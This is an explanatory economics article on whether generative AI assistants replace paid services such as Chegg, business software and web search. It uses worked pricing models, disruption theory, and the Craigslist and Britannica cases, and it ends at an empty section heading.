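# Whether generative AI replaces paid information services and software, and how to judge it

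## What counts as replacement, and the terms needed to judge it

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT answer questions, give advice and write programs, mostly at little or no cost to the user. They therefore compete with search engines, reference works, tutoring, professional advice and business software, which people have long bought or used in exchange for seeing advertisements. Some of the companies that sell these products and services are in serious trouble, while others are growing.

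Chegg, which sells homework help by subscription, was worth $14.7 billion in February 2021, according to *This $14 Billion Business Is Officially the First Company to Be Completely...* (Small, 2026). By 3 November 2026 its market value had fallen to $74 million, according to *Chegg’s (NYSE:CHGG) Q3 2026* (FinancialContent, 2026). *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors took $285 billion off the value of technology stocks in February 2026, within a day of the release of an AI tool for legal work. In December, Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, still reported quarterly revenue of $11.63 billion, up 13% on the year, but its shares fell more than 10% that evening, according to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026).

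People say that AI is "replacing" both companies, and they can't mean the same thing by it.

### The products

A general assistant is a chatbot that handles many kinds of request, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. One assistant competes with many specialised services at once, and bundling gives it an advantage. Varian pointed out in his 2001 survey, *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, that sellers of software and content like to bundle because adding another product costs them almost nothing. Someone who already has an assistant for writing emails also gets a homework tutor.

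AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google shows on some search results pages. Users don't ask for them, so a person can be counted as an AI user in a survey or traffic log without having chosen to use AI.

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, tests and revises software over many steps with little human input. It threatens software vendors in a different way from how generative AI hurt Chegg, because customers can use the agent to build their own programs (some call this "vibe coding") instead of renting software.

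Most business software today is subscription software, or software as a service (SaaS). It runs on the vendor's servers, and customers rent it by the month or year. Vendors usually charge per seat, which is the right of one named employee to use the program. This ties the vendor's income to the customer's headcount. If a company's support team shrinks from fifteen people to ten because AI handles the easy calls, the vendor loses a third of the seats even though the program is as useful as before.

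### Why a small loss can sink an information business

An information good is a product made of information, such as a database, an article or a program. It is costly to make but cheap to copy. Varian calls fixed costs with zero marginal cost (the cost of one more copy) the baseline case for such goods. Physical products rarely come close to it because nearly every factory runs into capacity limits.

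A seller who has already paid for development gains from any sale priced above the cost of making a copy, so two sellers of similar products can undercut each other until the price is almost zero. A printed *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost $1,600 when Microsoft brought out Encarta, a CD encyclopedia with second-tier content, at $49.95. Shapiro and Varian's textbook *Information Rules* opens its chapter *Pricing Information* with this example. Course slides also titled *Pricing Information* (1998) list Britannica's responses, which were an online subscription at $2,000 a year, then one at $120, and a CD whose price fell from $200 to between $70 and $125. Britannica's sales still dropped 83% between 1990 and 1996. Sun, the computer maker, gave away StarOffice, its rival to Microsoft Office. But a price of zero brings in no money to pay for development, a problem that Bakos and Brynjolfsson's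 *Bundling Information Goods* raises at the start.

The same cost structure makes these firms fragile when revenue slips. Take two invented firms, each with revenue of 100 and a profit of 10:

| | Software vendor | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed costs | 80 | 20 |
| Costs that vary with sales | 10 | 70 |
| Profit | 10 | 10 |
| Profit after losing 15% of customers | −3.5 | 5.5 |

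The share of customers a firm can lose before its profit reaches zero is its profit divided by revenue less variable costs. That is 10/90, or 11%, for the vendor and 10/30, or 33%, for the shop. A 10% price cut wipes out either firm's profit, because the firm still serves every customer and saves no costs. Losing a tenth of its customers therefore hurts the vendor about as much as a 10% price cut, but it hurts the shop much less.

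In real accounts, other factors affect profit too. The Economist's *What ChatGPT's corporate victims have in common*, from late 2024, reported that revenue at the translation company RWS fell 4% over six months while profit fell 16%, though a new European patent scheme had also hurt the company. Firms can cut their fixed costs as well. In the third quarter of 2026, Chegg's revenue was 40% lower than a year before, but its net loss was smaller because it had cut so many costs. However, an information business's fixed costs are largely the pay of people who write, program and sell, and a firm that cuts those staff has less to offer against a free rival.

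AI itself fits the old pattern only in part. Training a model is one large payment up front, but every answer then uses computing power. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) treats the token, the small piece of text by which AI companies meter usage, as an unusual digital good: the buyer uses it up at once and can't resell it, and its marginal cost depends on chips, memory and energy. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) puts the two kinds of cost into one condition. Let F be the cost of training, p the price of a unit of usage, c the cost of running it and U all the usage the model will ever sell, discounted to today. Training pays if

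(p − c) × U ≥ F.

A model that costs $1 billion to train and earns $2 above running cost on each million tokens has to sell 500 trillion tokens to recover its training cost. A software vendor that builds on someone else's model pays the price p for every job its customers run instead of the training cost F, so its costs now rise with use. A heavy user on a flat subscription may cost the vendor more than they bring in.

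### Substitutes and complements

A substitute is a product that people use instead of another, so a fall in its price lowers demand for the other. A complement is a product that people use together with another, so a fall in its price raises demand for the other. Economists measure this relation by cross-price elasticity, which is the percentage change in demand for one product divided by the percentage change in the price of the other. It is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. Economists often have no AI price cut to study, since many assistants were free from launch, so they have to study how demand for other products changes after an assistant launches or its quality jumps.

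The same assistant can be a substitute for one paid product and a complement to another. For a student with an essay due, ChatGPT is a substitute for Chegg. Salesforce has released a plug-in that lets a salesperson use ChatGPT to plan a client meeting or update the sales records that Salesforce holds. If that makes the records more useful, ChatGPT is a complement to Salesforce. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, expects this to be the general case, with AI agents using existing software to do their work. He may be right, but a vendor might find it harder to charge for each employee if employees no longer open its program.

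Whether a technology replaces a product depends a lot on how the product is defined. Kahn gives the example of desktop publishing, which many people in the 1980s expected to kill commercial printing. Instead, the number of American print shops rose to a record 62,000 in 1995, partly because the technology let more people open one. Typesetters and paste-up artists did lose their jobs, and the extra competition later squeezed the shops' margins and forced many to merge. Desktop publishing was a substitute for typesetting and, for about a decade, a complement to printing. Someone who had asked only about "the printing industry" would have missed the effect on typesetting and probably misjudged the effect on printing.

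### Five outcomes that people confuse

Claims that AI is replacing a product usually rest on evidence for one of these:

1. AI can do the task.
2. People use AI for the task.
3. They stop using the old product.
4. They stop paying for the old product.
5. They keep the old product and pay less for it.

They often occur in roughly this order, but each can occur without the others. Most bad arguments about replacement treat evidence of one as proof of another.

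The language-learning app Duolingo shows that AI's ability to do a paid product's job may have little effect on that product's business. In late 2024 The Economist judged that ChatGPT could already imitate a half-decent French tutor, and that its mistakes would do a learner little harm. Two years later, Duolingo had 64.9 million daily users, up 29% in a year, and quarterly revenue of $309 million, up 13.7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). But revenue per daily user fell by about 12%. This could be an early sign of people paying less, or just the result of management's decision to prioritize user growth. We can't tell which from the totals.

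People who use AI haven't necessarily stopped using anything else. A programmer may ask a coding assistant a question and then check the answer on a forum. Surveys of AI use are therefore weak evidence of replacement unless they also cover what respondents did less of.

When people abandon a product, its seller may lose revenue late or not at all. Readers of Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions, never paid to read it. When its traffic halved over two years, as The Economist reported from Similarweb's data, the owner could lose revenue only through the other things it sold. In business software, contracts delay the loss. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, told analysts in December 2026 that the company had extended contract lengths across all segments. A customer whose staff stop using a program in the first year of a three-year contract keeps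 paying for two more years, so the loss doesn't show in the vendor's revenue until the contract ends.

Chegg is a case where people did stop paying. EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) reports that Chegg's academic services brought in $30.0 million in the third quarter of 2026, half as much as a year earlier.

The last outcome is the easiest to overlook, because the customer is still there. The customer may have cut seats, moved to a cheaper plan or negotiated a lower price at renewal, perhaps without using AI at all. Oliver Hart, a Harvard economist who won the Nobel prize for work on contracts, suggested to Kahn that some companies might experiment with building their own software only so that they can threaten to leave and get better terms. In that case AI reduces the vendor's revenue without doing any of the vendor's work. For a firm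 with the costs in the table above, a 10% discount across its customer base would be a crisis even if no customer left.

### Churn, net revenue retention and gross margin

Companies report separate measures for these losses. Churn is the share of subscribers who cancel in a given period. The period matters because churn of 5% a month adds up to a loss of about 46% of subscribers in a year. Net revenue retention is this year's revenue from last year's customers, as a percentage of what they paid last year. It includes the effects of cancellations and of cuts and increases in spending, but excludes new customers.

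Suppose a vendor has 100 customers, each renting 50 seats at $1,000 a year, for total revenue of $5 million. Over the next year, four customers cancel and thirty others cut back to 40 seats. Customer churn is only 4%, but the original customers now pay $4.5 million, so net revenue retention is 90%. If the vendor also signs new customers worth $0.8 million, total revenue grows 6% to $5.3 million. All three percentages are correct, but only net revenue retention shows the cuts by customers who stayed.

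Acquisitions make headline growth harder to interpret in the same way. According to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026), $470 million of Salesforce's revenue in the quarter above came from Informatica, a data-management company it had bought. Without Informatica, growth would have been about 8% instead of 13%. The lower figure doesn't show that existing customers are cutting back, but it gives a different basis for judging replacement.

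Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which includes the cost of running AI models. A vendor that charges $100 for a seat and spends $20 on serving it has a gross margin of 80%. If it adds an AI feature that uses $15 of computing and can't raise the price, the margin drops to 65%, even if it keeps every customer. Margins can also fall when revenue shrinks faster than direct costs. For example, Chegg reported a gross margin of 59% for the third quarter of 2025 and forecast 46% to 48% for the last quarter of 2026, though its mix of products had changed as well.

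### Difference-in-differences

None of these figures shows what caused the change. *The Economist* attributed part of Chegg's fall to a slump in online learning after the pandemic. By contrast, *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (Katz, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* added 420,000 digital subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, but it might have added more or fewer without chatbots. The effect of AI is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the latter.

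Difference-in-differences is a way of estimating it. The method compares the change in a group exposed to an event with the change in a group not exposed, or not yet exposed. Imagine a company with two study services, one for essays, which chatbots write well, and one for laboratory practicals, where they are little help:

| Subscribers | Year before a chatbot's launch | Year after |
|---|---|---|
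| Essay help | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Laboratory help | 100,000 | 85,000 |

Essay help fell from 100,000 subscribers to 60,000, and laboratory help fell from 100,000 to 85,000. The chatbot can't have caused the laboratory losses, so they must have another cause, such as fewer students or tighter budgets. If that cause affected both services equally, it accounts for 15,000 of the 40,000 subscribers essay help lost, and the chatbot accounts for the other 25,000. The calculation is (60,000 − 100,000) − (85,000 − 100,000) = −25,000.

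That comparison is valid only if the two groups would have moved alike without the event, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can test this directly, but an analyst with several years of earlier data can check whether the two services moved together before the event. If essay help was already declining relative to the other service before the launch, the method will wrongly attribute that existing decline to the chatbot.

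The comparison group can also bias the estimate. If chatbots help somewhat with laboratory work, they caused part of that service's loss of 15,000 subscribers, and the estimate is too small. If the company responds by moving its best tutors from essays to laboratory help, that service loses fewer subscribers than it otherwise would have, and the estimate is too large. The estimate also depends on the unit. If laboratory help had started with 20,000 subscribers and fallen to 17,000, its decline would still be 15%, and the chatbot's effect would still be 25 percentage points, but the effect in subscribers would be 37,000 rather than 25,000. An analyst should choose the unit before seeing the results.

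A workable way to judge a particular service is to ask first whether a worse but cheaper product can win in its market at all, then whether users have moved, what they will pay, and whether customers could build the service themselves instead of buying it. Company accounts and share prices come last, since they are much easier to misread without the earlier answers.

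## When a worse but cheaper product can take a paid market

A cheaper product can take a paid product's customers without matching its quality. Economists usually study this with a model in which products differ only in quality and price. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) assumes that everyone prefers higher quality but that some people would pay more for it than others. Each buyer has a taste for quality, θ, and values a product of quality q at θ × q. The seller can't see anyone's θ, so it offers everyone the same prices and lets buyers choose.

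### A worked example

Suppose a market of size 1 in which buyers' tastes, θ, are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each buyer takes one product or none. A single seller offers quality 1 and pays almost nothing for each extra copy. At price p, everyone whose θ is above p buys. That is a share 1 − p of the market, so the seller earns p × (1 − p). The most profitable price is 0.50, at which half the market buys and the seller earns 0.25.

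Then a free rival of quality 0.4 appears. A buyer goes on paying only if the paid product, less its price, still beats the free one:

θ − p ≥ 0.4θ, or θ ≥ p ÷ 0.6.

If the seller holds its price at 0.50, the cut-off is 0.83, so it keeps a sixth of the market and earns 0.083. It earns more by cutting its price. At price p, its revenue is now p × (1 − p ÷ 0.6), which peaks at 0.15 when p is 0.30. The cut-off is then back at 0.5, so the seller has the same half of the market as before.

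For a free rival of any quality s below 1, the same algebra gives a best price of (1 − s) ÷ 2. At that price the seller keeps half the market and earns (1 − s) ÷ 4, so its loss comes entirely from the lower price and doesn't show up in its customer count. If it keeps its price at 0.50, it loses every customer to a free rival half as good, because the cut-off is then 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1.

With a fixed cost of 0.18 for making and maintaining the product, the seller made a profit of 0.07 before the rival came. Afterwards it covers that cost only if (1 − s) ÷ 4 is at least 0.18, so s can be at most 0.28. A free product with little more than a quarter of the paid one's quality therefore makes the business unviable, even after the best possible price cut. In general, the seller can cover its fixed cost only if s is no more than 1 minus four times that cost, so a seller with a fixed cost of 0.05 could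 still break even against a free rival of quality 0.8.

The closure can be wasteful, because the paid product may add more value than it costs to make. Against a free rival of quality 0.4, it is worth 0.225 more to its users than the rival would be. It costs 0.18 to make, but the seller collects only 0.15. The seller closes despite this added value whenever the free rival's quality is between 0.28 and 0.52.

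### Changing the assumptions

These results change easily, in ways that matter for AI. The table keeps the free rival's quality at 0.4 and the fixed cost at 0.18, and changes one other thing at a time.

| Case | Seller's price | Share of market | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0.50 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.070 |
| Free rival, seller holds its price | 0.50 | 17% | 0.083 | −0.097 |
| Free rival, seller cuts its price | 0.30 | 50% | 0.150 | −0.030 |
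| Rival charges its own best price | 0.33 | 56% | 0.185 | 0.005 |
| Buyers think the free product's quality is 0.7 | 0.15 | 50% | 0.075 | −0.105 |
| Checking the free product's answers costs 0.10 | 0.35 | 58% | 0.204 | 0.024 |
| Seller raises its quality to 1.2 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.200 | 0.020, less the cost of the improvement |
| Buyers use both, worth 1.2 together | 0.40 | 50% | 0.200 | 0.020 |

**The rival stays free.** If the rival had to make its money from the same buyers, it would charge about 0.07, and even that small price would let the better seller survive. Every answer an assistant gives costs money, so advertisers, investors or people on the paid plan have to keep paying for the free version.

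**Some buyers hardly care about quality.** Shaked and Sutton's *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982) uses income where Mussa and Rosen used taste, and assumes that the richest buyer has less than four times the income of the poorest. Competition between the better products then pushes their prices so low that nobody wants the weakest ones, even at a price of zero. But a free product can reduce a seller's revenue even if nobody uses it. If tastes run from 0.5 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, a lone seller charges 0.50 and serves everyone. When the free rival of quality 0.4 arrives, the seller's best price falls to 0.30, so it still serves everyone but earns 40% less.

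**Perceived quality.** Buyers act on the quality they perceive, which may differ from the actual quality. If an assistant's mistakes are fluent enough that buyers overrate its quality at 0.7, the paid product's seller has to price against 0.7. How long the misjudgement lasts depends on the mistake. A tourist soon finds out that a restaurant has closed, but someone with a badly drafted will may never find out.

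When buyers can't tell good work from bad, they may stop paying extra for good work. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), a theoretical paper, builds on George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets where buyers can't judge quality. In its model, a buyer checks work only if checking is reliable and cheap enough to be worth it, given the gap in value between careful and careless output. If half the work on offer is worth 1 to a buyer and half is worth 0.4, a buyer who can't tell them apart pays at most 0.7. Anyone whose careful work costs 0.8 to produce then leaves, which lowers the average value and what buyers will pay, so more careful producers leave.

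Production costs may also favour the worse product. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) assumes, without measuring it, that AI replaces human labour in routine content but only assists it in careful content, so cheaper AI cuts the cost of routine content by more. This would stop being true if AI learned to do the careful work too.

**The example assumes that using the free product takes no effort.** If buyers have to check its answers, the effort works like a price, and the equivalent of just under 0.06 per buyer is enough to keep the paid seller in business. The effort varies a lot by task. A programmer can run a piece of code and see whether it works, but a lawyer has to look up each case that an assistant cites. Sellers of professional tools often argue that this effort protects them, but that holds only if their customers don't have to check the paid tool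 as well.

**Each product is sold alone.** If the paid product instead comes with something that every buyer values at 0.3 and the free rival lacks, the seller's revenue falls from 0.42 to 0.34 when the rival appears. That is a loss of 20%, compared with 40% when the product is sold alone.

Moving years of records or learning a new program is a one-time cost of leaving a product. If it comes to 0.3 and the customer spreads it over three years, it counts for 0.1 a year. A seller that holds its price at 0.50 then keeps a third of the market, rather than the sixth it would keep if leaving cost nothing. People who have never bought the product face no such cost, so a seller protected only by switching costs may report low churn for years while new sign-ups dwindle. This protection is worth least where the customers are new every year, as students are.

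**The seller's quality is fixed.** A seller of quality Q facing a free rival of quality s earns (Q − s) ÷ 4. Against a rival at 0.4, it needs a quality of 1.12 to cover its costs, and it must then match every further gain by the rival to keep covering them. In Shaked and Sutton's model, both sellers earn more when the better one improves, because a wider quality gap weakens price competition. When two products have the same quality, the price falls to zero. If three or more sellers enter, none of them makes money. This may partly explain why several AI companies with models of similar quality all give a version away.

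**Buyers choose one product.** In Shaked and Sutton's model a buyer takes at most one product, but many people use an assistant alongside a paid service. Let b be the quality of the two used together. A buyer pays for the paid product only if it adds enough to what the free one gives, and the seller earns (b − s) ÷ 4. If the free product adds nothing for someone who has the paid one, b is 1 and the result is the same as in the original example. If the two don't overlap, b is 1.4 and the seller earns 0.25, as it did before the free product existed. Above 1.4 the free product is a complement, and the seller gains from it. The useful measure of a real service is how much it adds for a person who already has a free assistant, which can be much less than its advantage in a side-by-side test.

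### Christensen's account of disruption

The example holds the rival's quality fixed, but AI systems have kept improving. If the free rival's quality starts at 0.1, the seller with a fixed cost of 0.18 makes a profit of 0.045. If the rival improves to 0.2, the seller's profit falls to 0.02, and at 0.3 the seller loses 0.005. The seller keeps half the market in all three cases.

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave the best-known account of why established companies let this happen, which *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) restates. Established companies improve their products for their most demanding customers, who are usually the most profitable, and end up offering other customers more than they need. A smaller company with fewer resources starts with the customers they neglect and sells them something simpler and often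 cheaper. The established companies would rather spend their money elsewhere than fight over the least profitable buyers, so they leave that part of the market. The newcomers then compete only with each other and prices fall, so the best of them improve their products and move upmarket. Disruption has occurred when mainstream customers start to adopt the new product in volume.

The newcomer can start by selling to the least demanding existing customers or to people who weren't buying at all. Xerox sold expensive photocopiers to large corporations, while school librarians and bowling league organizers made do with carbon paper. In the late 1970s other companies sold those people small personal copiers, and over time took a large part of the market Xerox cared about.

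Mussa and Rosen's paper helps explain why some buyers go unserved. Selling a basic version to undemanding buyers gives the demanding ones something cheaper to switch to, so a monopolist often prefers to leave the bottom of the market unserved. In the worked example, if the lone seller added a basic version of quality 0.4 at a price of 0.10, its revenue would fall from 0.25 to 0.225 at best, so it chooses to sell to only half the market. A free rival can easily win the other half, and the seller has no reason to notice because those people were never its customers.

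Christensen and colleagues also claim that mainstream customers typically won't switch to a cheaper product until it is good enough. In the quality-and-price model, by contrast, a large enough price gap makes people switch at any level of quality. If Christensen and colleagues are right, a paid service might look safe for years and then lose its customers quickly.

AI assistants fit the theory only loosely. They serve many people who never paid for a tutor or a lawyer, which is the kind of start the theory describes. But Google is larger and has more resources than Chegg, while the theory is about smaller entrants with fewer resources. For some tasks, assistants also compete for the best customers from the start. Under the theory, an established company attacked head-on like this fights back and usually wins. In Christensen's study of disk-drive makers, only 6% of the entrants that took this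 route succeeded. Christensen and his co-authors attributed Uber's success partly to regulation, which had left taxi companies with little practice at innovating, but few software companies are in that position.

### How well the theory fits its own cases

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory on the 77 examples in Christensen's first two books on it. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), they describe how they interviewed one or more experts on each case, without mentioning disruption until the end. They asked about four elements of the theory:

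| Element of the theory | Cases where experts disagreed |
|---|---|
| Established companies were steadily improving their products | 24 (31%) |
| They had overshot what customers needed | 60 (78%) |
| They were able to respond | 30 (39%) |
| They floundered as a result | 29 (38%) |

Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four. Salesforce, then the upstart, was one that fit well. Printed directories such as the Yellow Pages did not fit. They lost to search engines although nobody thought the directories had become too good, and their publishers had no affordable way to respond. A doctor who was asked whether surgery had overshot its patients' needs wondered if that would mean "too little risk of death".

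This is a survey of expert opinion, and experts can be wrong about a case. But Christensen and his co-author had picked the cases to illustrate the theory, so the sample should have favoured it. The journal later printed responses by Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman (2016). Vázquez Sampere and Bienenstock disputed the conclusions. Christensen and colleagues would add that full substitution can take decades, which makes it hard to say when a company has survived.

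The finding on overshoot is evidence against Christensen's explanation, but not much evidence about whether cheap products win. Nobody in the worked example has more quality than they want. Buyers leave because the extra quality costs more than it is worth to them. The experts explained some of the cases this way, saying that computer animation replaced hand animation because drawing by hand was too expensive. So a company can lose customers to a cheaper product even when those customers still want a better one.

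The last row of the table is the more useful one for judging AI. In more than a third of the cases, which were chosen because they were dramatic, the established companies didn't lose a substantial share of their market. For example, credit scoring helped banks lend, and online law schools served different students from physical ones. Some predicted disruptions never happened. Christensen and Raynor wrote in 2003 that ultrasound would displace other medical imaging, but X-ray tomography and MRI improved faster, and ultrasound stayed in niches such as prenatal care. The relative speed of improvement, which is the gap between Q and s, decided that case.

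King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, attributes failure to other causes, such as old commitments like pensions, changes in the scale at which production is cheap, and simple probability when many new companies enter. He also asks whether the new market is worth winning. Kodak once led the North American digital camera market with a 28% share, but it went bankrupt because digital cameras brought in no regular film sales. Fujifilm did well by using its knowledge of chemicals to make coatings for flat screens. A publisher that builds an excellent chatbot could end up in Kodak's position if the going price of an answer is zero.

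### Classified advertising

The best measurements of what a free product does to a paid one come from Craigslist, a website where people post classified ads, mostly for free. Craigslist reached different American cities in different years, so researchers can study its effects using difference-in-differences. Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu did this in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (2014), comparing newspapers that relied heavily on classified ads with those that relied on them less.

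Seamans reports in *New Research Looks at Craigslist's Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers* that papers dependent on classified advertising cut their classified rates by 20.7% relative to less dependent papers after Craigslist arrived. Buyers of classified advertisements saved an estimated $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. The 20.7% probably understates the full effect, because it misses any cuts that the less dependent papers also made and doesn't count the advertisers who left.

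Craigslist didn't offer news, but the news business changed too. At the same papers, subscription prices rose 3.3%, circulation fell 4.4%, and rates for display advertisements fell 3.1%. Subscription prices probably rose because newspapers had kept them low to sell readers' attention to advertisers, and each reader now brought in less advertising money. An analyst who looked only at news would have found no new competitor to explain the price rises.

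The losses then lowered the quality of the product. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (2021) used Craigslist's staggered arrival across counties from 1995 to 2009 and found a significant fall in newsroom and management staff. In the worked example, such cuts can lead to further losses. Suppose the seller facing a free rival of quality 0.4 cuts its fixed cost from 0.18 to 0.15, just enough to break even on its revenue of 0.15. If the cuts lower its quality from 1 to 0.9, its revenue falls to 0.125 and it loses money again.

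Craigslist is weaker evidence about *worse* products, because a free listing that anyone can search may well be better than three lines of newsprint.

### Encyclopedias

Encarta was worse than *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Microsoft licensed its text from Funk & Wagnalls, which sold its encyclopedia in supermarkets, according to the Tuck School of Business case on Britannica. But Encarta cost $49.95 and Britannica cost $1,600, so a family had to value Britannica's higher quality at more than $1,550 to choose the books. Many families didn't even pay the $49.95, because computer makers included Encarta with new machines, according to NYU Stern's *Britannica and Encarta* (2002).

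The sales figures look like a clean example of a worse product winning, but they are messier than that. Govindarajan and Kopallé (2002), in *Encyclopædia Britannica, Inc. (B)*, estimate the company's sales for each year:

| Year | Sales ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 650 |
| 1991 | 627 |
| 1992 | 586 |
| 1993 | 540 |
| 1994 | 453 |
| 1995 | 405 |
| 1996 | 325 |

A fall of half is much smaller than the 83% in the course slides on Britannica, but the slides may count printed sets rather than dollars. More importantly, sales had already dropped 10% by 1992, the year before Encarta came out, so something else caused that drop. *The Crisis at Encyclopædia Britannica* (Greenstein and Devereux, 2017) lists the spread of the personal computer among the causes, along with Encarta and the difficulty of turning books into software. Sales fell a further 45% between 1992 and 1996, and no one has a comparison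 group that would show how much of that Encarta caused.

Britannica's pricing shows why a company that sees the threat may still respond badly. A printed set cost $200 to $300 to produce and a CD-ROM $1.50. In 1994 the company gave the CD-ROM free to anyone who bought the books and charged $995 for the disc alone. This pricing protects sales of the books, and the lone seller in the example offers no basic version for the same reason. It makes no sense once a rival sells a basic version for $49.95, and by 1995 the disc's price was around $200.

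Greenstein (2021) argues in *The Reference Wars* that Britannica's managers understood the threat and had the technical skill to meet it, but couldn't manage the conflicts caused by running the old and new businesses side by side. He agrees with Christensen that the old business is important, but not that managers overlook the newcomer. In October 1999 Britannica put its full text online for free. It had 350 employees at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999), but had once had a sales force of 2,300.

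### When cheap output makes the market worse

So far, buyers have always gained from the free product, even when the seller closed. With only the free product, of quality 0.4, buyers in the example get a total value of 0.20, compared with 0.125 when the seller had no rival and charged 0.50. But *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a way in which cheap AI output could leave people worse off overall even as prices fall.

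They start from the same model and subtract one more term. A buyer gets

θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD),

where D is the amount of AI-made content on the market, η scales it, and β is how much the clutter bothers buyers. The last term stands for the time and effort of finding something good among the rest. Each AI producer ignores the clutter it adds for everybody else, as a factory may ignore its smoke. If β is above some threshold, a fall in the cost of AI output lowers total welfare, meaning the gains of buyers and sellers added together. Prices fall, but the clutter costs more than the savings, and some of the people who care most about quality give up on the market.

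The result depends on who bears the cost. In the worked example, the free rival of quality 0.4 now brings a clutter cost of 0.1 for everyone who buys or uses either product. Because the cost is the same for both products, it doesn't affect the choice between them, and the seller still charges 0.30 and earns 0.15. But total welfare, leaving out the fixed cost, falls from 0.375 before the rival arrived to 0.3375. It falls for any clutter cost above about 0.054. The buyers as a group lose only if the clutter cost is above 0.2, the amount by which the price fell. Between about 0.054 and 0.2, the buyers gain, but the seller loses more than they gain.

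If the same cost of 0.1 falls only on users of the free product, it is the checking cost in the earlier table. The paid seller then earns 0.204, because people will pay to avoid the clutter. So Zhang and Zhang's result holds only if customers can't escape the clutter by going to a trusted seller. That is plausible for someone searching a large online shop for a novel, but much less so for a law firm logging in to a database it has used for twenty years. Zhang and Zhang suggest a label for verified human work, which would let buyers escape the clutter, and a tax on AI output equal to the harm that one more unit does.

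Nobody has measured β. Zhang and Zhang set it to 2.0 in their baseline simulation so that welfare would rise and then fall as AI output grows, and even there the arrival of AI raises welfare by 261%. The share of potential buyers who buy human work falls from 14.4% to 12.8%, while another 35.4%, most of whom bought nothing before, buy AI work. (Zhang and Zhang report a 72.3% fall in the average price, but their own prices and market shares imply about 42%.) In a second simulation, human creators almost vanish before about 18% of them recover. The 18% isn't a forecast either, because the researchers searched for settings in which some but not all of the creators survive.

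Books are the best place to look for the effect because AI has flooded that market. According to *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025, and more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text. Average quality fell, but Reimers and Waldfogel calculate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by 7% in 2025. Another version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, calls the gain modest.

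Authors fared worse than readers. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) examined the full text of books and found that the mass entry of AI titles reduced sales of human-written ones. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found a similar pattern in creative goods more widely: AI products crowded out others, while the quality and variety of what people bought went up. In the example, readers gain and human authors lose whether the clutter cost is moderate or zero. The 7% can't settle which it is, because Reimers and Waldfogel used a nested logit, a model of how people choose among many options. In its usual form, that model treats every added title as a gain and leaves out the effort of sorting through the rest.

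## Testing whether AI answers replace web search and visits to websites

Advertisers pay for web search and most of the websites it leads to, so people have no subscription to cancel when an AI answer replaces one of these sites. Analysts can count visits instead. The number of visits from search equals the number of searches times the clicks per search. A chatbot can reduce the number of searches if people take their questions to it, and an AI Overview can reduce the clicks per search because the answer is already on Google's results page.

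Google's search income depends on clicks on ads. Suppose 100 searches lead to 50 visits to websites and 5 clicks on ads. If AI Overviews prevent 10 of the visits but none of the ad clicks, websites lose a fifth of their visits from search and Google loses no ad income. If people use a chatbot instead for 20 searches about history and grammar, on which nobody advertises, websites lose visits and Google keeps its 5 ad clicks. If the 20 searches are for hotels and running shoes, websites lose visits and Google loses ad clicks.

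### Before-and-after counts

The most quoted figures compare traffic at two dates. The research firm SparkToro found that 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a website, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Search Engine Roundtable reported that every 1,000 searches produced 276 clicks to the open web. SparkToro's earlier figures for zero-click searches were 49% in 2019, 65% in 2020 and 58.5% in 2024, according to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand*. Taken at face value, the share jumped in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, and was lower in 2024, after it came out. SparkToro advises caution because it changed data providers and methods between studies.

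A before-and-after count of visits to a single website can't show how much of a loss each cause produced. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. ChatGPT came out seven months into that period and AI Overviews two years into it, and other things changed too, such as how Google ranked the site. Shares of traffic are even weaker evidence. Search supplied almost 44% of the *New York Times*'s traffic in 2022 and 36.5% in April 2025, but that share could have fallen without the loss of a single search visitor if more readers came by other routes.

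Even a rough comparison group helps show how much of a fall in clicks is due to AI answers. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that the click rate on unpaid results fell 61% between June 2024 and September 2025 on searches with AI Overviews, as PPC Land reported. But UCLA Anderson Review notes that the rate also fell 41% over a year on searches without an overview, and nobody has explained why. Much of the 61% drop may therefore have had other causes.

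In a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults in March 2025, participants clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of their searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without. Google said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The objection is reasonable in principle, because Google shows summaries mostly for questions, and people might click on fewer results for those searches even without a summary.

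### Following people who start using chatbots

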